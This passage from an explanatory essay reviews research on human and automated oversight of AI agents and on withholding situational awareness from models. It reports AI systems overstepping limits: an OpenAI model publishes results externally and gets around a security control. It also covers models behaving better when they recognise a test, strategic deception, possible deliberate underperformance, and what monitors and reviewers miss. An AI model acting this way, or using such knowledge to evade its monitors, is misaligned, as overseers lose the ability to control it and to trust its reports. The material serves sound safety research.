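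People do not always pay closer attention when they get fewer prompts, either. Yan let some participants set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% when participants were asked about every action. Most had chosen the rule "ask" and then approved the action when asked. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which slightly weakens the comparison.

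Reviewers seem to become less strict over months of reviewing agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Some of the extra trust could be deserved, because the agents may have improved over the same months and the study did not measure code quality.

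Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that using agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An engineer who no longer writes migration scripts slowly loses the skill to spot a bad one, and an engineer who rarely has to step in stops following the work. The paper also warns that training could reinforce poor oversight. It recommends interfaces that make reviewers stop and think, rotation between reviewers, and practice to maintain their skills.

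Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support the point about skill, but people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding faults than people who seldom did. However, a study of 36 people in single sessions could easily miss a slow decline in the ability to find faults.

### Choosing what the reviewer sees

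An engineer can't read all 400 actions of the migration with care, so something has to pick out the decisions worth reading. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can do this. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts, all drawn from software work:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete requirements from a task description, and the model has to find behavior in the code that the description no longer covers.
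- In SilentSwap, they change what the code does in ways that existing tests don't detect, such as marking answers by similar meaning instead of exact wording.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. On the real sessions, their scores for finding the decision and the evidence for it ranged from 0.26 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Most of the higher scores came with a method that groups related actions and links each group to its source in the code or conversation. The method raised scores in most settings and needed no extra training.

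AgentMonBench tests only models, so it gives no human detection rate. But a monitor performing at this level would often leave out the decision the user would have objected to, and an engineer who read only what the monitor selected would miss it too.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI found in practice that checking actions one at a time was not enough. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it published results outside the company although OpenAI had told it to share them only internally. In another, it got around a security control while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught this behavior.

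OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows the full sequence of actions in a task. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

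This is evidence for monitoring whole trajectories, but it is hard to say how strong, because OpenAI gave no detection rates, tested the monitor on situations the company already knew about and graded the severity itself. OpenAI has since added more automation ahead of the human reviewer. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before a human response.

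OpenAI describes a model that went too far in pursuing the user's goal, rather than one that had developed its own aims. The incidents are therefore closer to everyday failures than to value drift, but a model that learns what an approval system misses would be a problem either way.

### When an agent loses its instructions

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gave no figures, but experiments on compaction, where a summary replaces the older part of a full context window, suggest why forgetting instructions could matter. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models in four areas where failures were common. The rate of what the study calls loss of control was 87% when the summary left out the user's limits and confirmation requirements, and zero when the summary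 kept them or the model had the full context.

Instructions can lose their effect even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as conversations grew longer, agents increasingly broke prohibitions but still did what their instructions required. The maintenance assistant might file every progress report on time after it has lost track of the rule against touching the live server, and an engineer who checks only the reports would not notice the problem.

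These results are evidence against crude limits on memory within a task. Suppose the engineer approves the migration plan on the condition that the assistant wait a week before deleting the old database. If a reset in hour 12 wipes the conversation but keeps the list of remaining steps, the deletion stays on the list but the condition is lost. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes pinning such constraints so that compaction can't remove them. Pinning them takes a few lines of text and should barely reduce the assistant's usefulness.

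### More reviews or better-informed reviews?

Hossain and colleagues' four versions of the approval prompt show what better information gains and what it costs.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
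| The same facts, with the relevant steps connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Between the first version and the last, approvals of forbidden requests fell by 30.8 percentage points and approvals of legitimate ones fell by 5.8, a ratio of 0.19. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Connecting the facts added a smaller gain that could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that involved several intermediate steps.

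A company could instead spend the time on a second review. Two people who each see the short description take about 33 seconds in total. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, they let through 30% of forbidden requests and 84% of legitimate ones. One person with the connected facts takes the same time and does slightly better on both measures. The real gap is probably wider, because two people who lack the same facts will tend to make the same mistakes.

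When bad requests are rare, better-informed review takes a lot of time and blocks many legitimate requests for each extra bad one it stops. Half the requests in the experiment were forbidden. If only one in 100 were, and people behaved the same way, the best version would stop about 31 more forbidden actions in 10,000 requests than the short description. It would also block about 580 more legitimate ones and take 47 more hours. That is about an hour and a half of attention and 19 needless refusals for each additional forbidden action stopped, which would be unreasonable for listing files but might be worthwhile for deleting a customer database. The migration has about three irreversible actions, so reviewers could spend far more than 33 seconds on each.

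Reviewers also need a source of evidence. Hossain and colleagues' system records every action and tracks which files the agent made from which others. It recognised 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when its records were incomplete. When used as an automatic gate with complete records, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded against one small model from 43% to 5%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 87% to 83%. A company could let such a gate handle the clear cases and send those with missing evidence to human reviewers.

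More frequent review can save time, as the migration example showed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate steps shortened tasks by 13.5%. But extra stops use up reviewers' attention, so it matters which work the system refers to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

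None of these experiments tested an agent whose values had drifted and that wanted to mislead its reviewer. Li and colleagues' compromised agents come closest, and fewer than one person in ten noticed them. Reviewing a deceptive agent more often would achieve little if every request came with the agent's own account of its work. The reviewer would need a record that the agent can't write or alter, like the one Hossain and colleagues built.

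## Can a model know what its task requires without knowing its whole situation?

A model trying to mislead its reviewers would need to know that they exist, and it would be more likely to succeed if it knew what they look at. The fourth design withholds such facts from a model while leaving it the facts it needs for its job. This works only if a developer can tell the two kinds of facts apart and the model doesn't infer the withheld ones.

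### Five kinds of self-knowledge

Researchers usually call a model's knowledge about itself **situational awareness**. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. **Evaluation awareness** is a narrower term for recognizing a test as a test. Restricting all situational awareness would be too broad, because it includes knowledge a model needs for its task, such as which server the maintenance assistant may change. Dividing self-knowledge by the tasks that need it helps designers decide what to restrict.

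| Kind | What the maintenance assistant might know | Work that needs it | Risk it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | It may change the test server but not the live one | Nearly all agent work | The model knows what damage it could do |
| Skill limits and confidence | It tends to misread dates in older code | Any work where it can ask for help or decline | Small, though a schemer could judge which tricks would succeed |
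| Identity as an AI | It is a program and can't meet a supplier for lunch | Honest dealings with people, realistic plans | The model may imitate the AIs it has read about |
| Training process | Developers rewarded it for code that passes tests | AI research and engineering | It may act to avoid being changed, or interfere with training |
| Testing and oversight | Which actions trigger an alert, and what safety tests look like | Building tests and monitors | It may behave well only when someone is watching |

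A model that knows too little about its permissions or weaknesses makes everyday mistakes, such as changing the wrong server or confidently giving a wrong date. Knowledge of its training and oversight matters mainly for a larger concern, that the model will secretly work against its developers. In principle, a developer could therefore withhold most of what a scheming model would use without causing more errors in the billing software.

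*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides self-knowledge differently, into five ascending levels. A model first recognizes that it is an AI, then distinguishes contexts such as testing and real use, then understands its training. At the fourth level it reasons about how its answers will affect its own future, and at the fifth it predicts its own behavior and limitations. The paper places the danger at the top two levels. But the fifth level includes knowing one's own weak spots, which is why the maintenance assistant asks for help with dates. Restricting every model to the first three levels would therefore remove some of the most useful self-knowledge.

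### Jobs that need the dangerous kind

Debugging training code is the hardest case for this sorting. Suppose an AI company asks a model to find out why the training run for the model's successor keeps crashing. If the cause is a full disk, the model needs the error messages and the code that saves files. It doesn't need to know which model the run will produce, and the company could remove that model's name.

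But suppose the fault is in the reward, which gives the new model credit for flattering users. The model repairing it has to understand what the training encourages, and it then knows a good deal about how developers shape models like itself. The essay *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* describes the danger in a similar case, where a misaligned model that knows it is editing a frontier model's training code could interfere with the run. The company can't withhold this knowledge and still get the repair, so for protection it has to require sign-off before anyone uses the changed code.

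Some tasks also require information about oversight. If the maintenance assistant has to repair the service that logs its own actions, it must learn what the service records. If a user asks whether anyone else will read a conversation, a model with no information about monitoring can only reply that it doesn't know. One sentence about the company's policy would let it answer properly, without details of which words trigger a review.

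One of Google's tests of situational awareness shows how close dangerous self-knowledge can be to ordinary competence. The agent's task requires it to write more text at once than a setting allows, so it has to notice the limit and change its own configuration. An engineer who had given permission for this would call it good troubleshooting. The change is worrying because the agent doesn't have permission, and in this case locking the configuration file prevents it, whatever the model knows.

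### What models know about themselves

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, was an early large test. Sixteen models answered more than 13,000 questions that required them, among other things, to recognize their own writing, predict their own behavior and judge whether a text came from a test or from real use. Every model beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

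*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of those questions in a broader test of 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The test has 15 parts in four groups: thinking about one's own thinking, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. On a shorter version, the median model scored 57.9, while three groups of 12 people averaged between 62.7 and 66.7.

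The median model did better than people at judging whether a text came from testing, training or public use, but much worse at self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group of people was about 50% ahead. The models' work often requires self-awareness but seldom requires spotting tests, so they were comparatively weak at the skill they need more. The comparison is rough because few people have any practice at sorting texts this way, and because the researchers gave every human participant full marks for recognizing their own writing, which widened the gap in self-awareness.

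One part of the self-awareness group measures whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. The model answers a question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. Its score is

$$\frac{\text{right answers it claimed to know} + \text{wrong answers it admitted not knowing}}{\text{all questions}}$$

This rewards modesty on hard questions. A model that gets one question in ten right and always says "no" scores 90%, even though it can't identify which answer was right. Another part compares stated confidence with results. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, it is off by 30 percentage points. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an engineer decide which repairs to check.

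An assistant's self-knowledge is useful if it helps separate likely mistakes from the rest of its work. Suppose the assistant makes 100 repairs involving dates and gets 20 wrong. An engineer who checks 25 at random will find about five of the mistakes. If the engineer instead checks the 25 repairs the assistant marked as least certain, and 15 of the mistakes are among them, that check will find about three times as many.

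OpenAI's September 2025 article on why language models hallucinate gives an example of the gain in honesty. On short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Its rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower, while its rate of correct answers was only 2 points lower. The two models differ in many ways, so the newer model's better knowledge of its limits may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who restricted this kind of self-knowledge would probably get more everyday failures.

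### Leaving facts out of the prompt

The simplest way to withhold facts from an agent is to leave them out of its prompt. Many agents start work with a long prompt from the developer, and a company can omit the model's name, the audit schedule and the rules that trigger an alert. This takes almost no effort and would not affect the assistant's work on most repairs. The approach resembles blind review, in which a referee does a better job because they don't know who the author is.

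*Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* lists giving the model false information as another option. This is much riskier than withholding information. An assistant that believes the live server is a test copy may be careless with real customer records. If it discovers the deception, it learns that its developers' statements are unreliable and may not believe them later when they need it to.

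Even when the prompt doesn't describe a model's situation, the model's surroundings can contain clues about it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reproduces some of the model's reasoning during tests. In an easier version of the task with the output limit, Gemini inferred from instructions pointing it to a configuration file that this was probably a test of whether it would modify its own constraints, though nobody had told it so. Test designers can remove such clues one at a time, but every artificial setting has some.

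### Filtering the training data

A more thorough method is to remove the relevant text before training, so that the model never learns it. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data from which text related to biological weapons had been filtered out. The pipeline first searched each document for words on a blocklist, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the full two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to keep.

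The classifier used to filter out biology material took 0.83% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in their tests. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject.

A filter for text about AI should also be inexpensive to run, since the software works the same way whatever the topic. The lack of side effects is less likely to carry over. Few customers need detailed virology, but many want help with software that uses language models, and AI companies want models that can do AI research. A blocklist would also be harder to write, because words such as "model", "training" and "test" are common in text on other subjects. A narrower filter might be enough. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests removing detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model infer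 when somebody is watching.

Newer methods may make narrow filters more practical. *DETER* (2026) reports Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering single tokens gives a better balance between what a model forgets and what it retains, and that the method works better as models grow. If a research paper describes a monitor in two sentences, a filter could then remove those two and keep the rest.

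*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt. This limit matters more for self-knowledge than for biology, because an ordinary user's prompt rarely contains a recipe for a pathogen, while an agent's working files are full of facts about its own situation.

There is also dispute about how much of the protection comes from ignorance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that complete filtering makes a model's weights independent of the removed text but doesn't limit how quickly the model can learn the subject later. A one-pass change to some of an unfiltered model's weights, with no change to its outputs, made it relearn more slowly than a filtered model, so relearning speed is a poor measure of how much a model doesn't know. The proof also doesn't rule out a model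 learning much of a subject from the remaining text, and plenty of text relevant to self-knowledge would remain.

### Models that never read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to testing a filter for self-knowledge. The researchers trained four models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed general discussion of AI and stories about evil machines, about 9% of the documents, from one model's data. They added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the data for two others, in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers.

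| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the added text covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% | – |

In the first set of scenarios, filtering lowered capability by one point and misaligned choices by 14 points, a ratio of 0.07. Adding good examples lowered capability by four points and misaligned choices by 36, a ratio of 0.11. Both ratios are approximate because the researchers trained each model only once, so a one-point difference in capability could be chance. They also measured capability after a further stage of training, while the scenario results in the table are for models without that stage.

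The experiment measured what the models chose, not what they knew about themselves, which is a bigger limitation for the question of self-knowledge. By design, the filter left basic knowledge of AI in place, and the prompts told each model that it was an AI. The filtered model may have made misaligned choices less often simply because it was trained on fewer stories about AIs that grab power. If so, the result is little evidence about whether it helps to keep a model ignorant of its situation.

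Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out text, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. Filtering seems to contribute little once a model has good examples. It is also less convenient because the developer has to train a model from the start, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips even for a model this small. Good examples were effective when the researchers added them in the last 1% of training, and capability then fell by two points instead of four.

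### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such method, circuit breaking, which trains the model further on two collections of text. The training keeps the model's internal states the same on text it should still handle normally and pushes them in unrelated directions on forbidden text, so that the model can't do anything sensible with the forbidden text.

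Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained dangerous facts, but the protection didn't last. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason: unlearning may suppress a behavior without removing the knowledge underneath.

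For self-knowledge, choosing the two collections is itself a problem, because descriptions of software tests, which belong in the one to keep, share most of their vocabulary with descriptions of safety tests, which belong in the one to forget. Training may also teach concealment. Sahoo and colleagues point out that ordinary feedback training can penalize a model for writing that it is being tested, but not for noticing it silently. A developer who trained away such remarks might end up with a model that recognizes as many tests as before but no longer mentions them.

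### Dampening awareness of tests from inside

The fourth method changes the model's internal states while it runs. Researchers find a pattern of activity that appears when the model treats its situation as artificial, then subtract it and repeat the test. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to the model's system card. With the patterns dampened, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behavior had depended on noticing that the scenario looked staged.

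Unlike the other three methods, this one lets a developer dampen the pattern during tests and release the model unchanged, so customers lose nothing. This makes the tests more accurate, but it reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results. Dampening the pattern can also disturb other things in the model, and a model that misbehaves with altered internal states might not do so in real use.

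Google's own tests show why such measurements are needed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried harder to provoke them. When Gemini recognized a scenario as a test, it usually acted more safely, so the measured rates may be too low. For example, if a model recognized 40% of scenarios as tests and never misbehaved in those, a measured rate of 2.5% would mean that it misbehaved in 4.2% of the scenarios it didn't recognize.

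Recognizing a test sometimes had the opposite effect and led Gemini to misbehave. Suspecting a test can also make a model less useful. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro had a calculator that gave wrong answers. It reasoned that a strange tool might be deliberate in an environment like this, and that it should probably stick with the tool's results. An accountant's AI assistant that reasoned this way about a real spreadsheet would pass on the errors.

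### Inability as a safety argument

Google's safety case for its Gemini models is the most developed argument that limited awareness lowers risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketched how developers could make one about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer doesn't share. One approach was to show that the model is unable to scheme.

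Google's version begins with three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, research or a company's decisions. Google argues that all three require both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human, so a model that lacks either is very unlikely to cause severe harm.

In November 2025, Google reported that a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of 11 challenges in situational awareness and one of four in stealth. In one stealth challenge, an agent handles customer support tickets under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations. To get the best score, the agent has to work out when it can break the rules unnoticed. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was still well short of the level of concern.

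Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google answered that the model lacked the stealth and awareness to turn this tendency into severe harm. Google couldn't rely entirely on the model's inclinations, so it relied on these limits to its abilities.

Gemini 3 Pro failed eight of the awareness challenges, yet its reasoning in several transcripts clearly showed that it knew it was a language model in an artificial environment. The challenges measure whether a model can find and use details of its setting, which is a different skill from recognizing a test. A model could also fail on purpose. Google looked for deliberate underperformance and found none, but it would be hardest to detect in a very stealthy model.

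If severe harm requires both stealth $S$ and awareness $A$, the chance that a model is capable of it is

$$P(S \text{ and } A) = P(S) \times P(A \mid S)$$

Restricting awareness helps by lowering the second factor, $P(A \mid S)$. But stealth and awareness probably both grow with general ability, so halving the chance of awareness may not halve the chance that the model is dangerous, as it would if the two were independent. A model with the stealth of a top human would almost certainly be good at working out its situation, so $P(A \mid S)$ may stay close to one whatever its developer leaves out of the prompt. The restriction is therefore likely to protect least when the model is most capable of deceiving people. Barrett and colleagues object that developers build awareness into their products anyway, which is another reason to expect $P(A \mid S)$ to stay high.

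Google has since planned for what to do when the argument fails. Its April 2026 framework sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that it might significantly undermine human control. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, considering how well aligned the model seems and how good the defenses are. If internal use looks too risky, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses this level alongside separate reviews of alignment and loss of control, so the model's inability is now one part of a wider safety case.

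### How withheld facts come back

Models can infer facts about their situation that nobody told them. In an example from Sahoo and colleagues, a model reasons that safety tests tend to involve more and more sensitive questions, and that its current conversation does too, so it is probably in a safety test. It also reasons that developers retrain systems that fail such tests, so failing this one could lead to changes in itself. Each step uses ordinary logic, so training that improves a model's reasoning in medicine or law also improves its ability to make these inferences.

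Sahoo and colleagues conclude from this that no general method can both improve a model's reasoning about the world and provably prevent any improvement in its reasoning about itself, which they call an impossibility result. The result is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the model already has some facts about itself, and the underlying theorem shows only that awareness will not fall and that it will rise once the improvement is large enough, not how far it will rise. A model that had never learned what safety tests look like would lack the first step of the example. Filtering can therefore slow the inference down, but a better reasoner needs fewer facts, and an agent that works in a real company for a month sees thousands of them.

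Continual learning restores withheld facts even when the model makes no clever inferences, because the model keeps learning after the developer's last change. The maintenance assistant might note in its second week that the security team reviews permission changes on Fridays, which is the kind of memory DeChant warned about. Filtered models can use facts that appear in their prompts, so one such note could undo the effect of an expensive filter.

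Users also give a model much of the information that its developers leave out. *Situational Awareness is (mostly) here to stay* notes that programmers routinely give a coding agent the entire project, including its history and all the surrounding documents, because the agent does better work that way. Those documents may well describe the tests and the monitoring. It concludes that developers can do little about situational awareness outside evaluations and a few special cases. That seems right for coding agents. A chatbot that helps with recipes gets far less information about its surroundings, and keeping it ignorant of its oversight would lose almost nothing, though it also has little power to do harm.

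### The case for telling the model

Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains to the model what it is, how Anthropic trains it and why people need to be able to oversee and correct it. Anthropic promises to tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and asks it to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

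Anthropic's main reason is that it wants the model to understand and ideally share the reasoning behind its rules, so that it will hopefully also behave well in situations nobody foresaw. It also wants Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity rather than as the robot of science fiction. A model without an accurate account of itself will still form some picture of what it is, and the most readily available material is stories about AIs that turn on their makers. Honesty is also useful in practice because a company may one day have to tell a model "this is real, please stop" and need the model to believe it.

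The results of *Alignment Pretraining* partly fit this view. The model trained on stories of AIs facing temptation and choosing well did far better than the model trained on almost nothing about AI. After further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs ended up better than the unfiltered one after this further training, possibly because developers can more easily train away a behavior that a model has a clear concept of.

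But the added documents were invented examples of good conduct, not accurate descriptions of a model's own training and monitoring, and the models were too small to plan a deception. The experiment supports giving a model good examples to follow, but it doesn't show whether telling a model how its overseers work makes it safer.

The disagreement is over how far a developer is willing to rely on the model's values. Withholding knowledge is a precaution against bad values, while full disclosure helps the model act on its values, whether they are good or bad. Nobody can yet verify a model's values, so a developer has to choose without knowing whether they are good. The choice is easier for everyday failures, because accurate knowledge of tools, permissions and weak spots prevents errors under either policy.

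The two policies also overlap more than they seem to. Anthropic accepts that it has to balance honesty toward Claude against the need to test it in artificial scenarios, so its policy stops short of complete disclosure. A developer can tell a model the truth about its general situation while withholding the details. Bank staff know that cameras record the counter and that auditors visit, and few of them resent not knowing the date of the next audit or which camera is broken. The company could likewise use the maintenance assistant's prompt to tell it that it is an AI, that engineers log and review its work, and that some of its tasks may be tests, without revealing which commands trigger an alert or what the monitor tends to miss. An agent that works on the logging service does need to know these things, so the company can give that job to a separate agent with no access to customer data.
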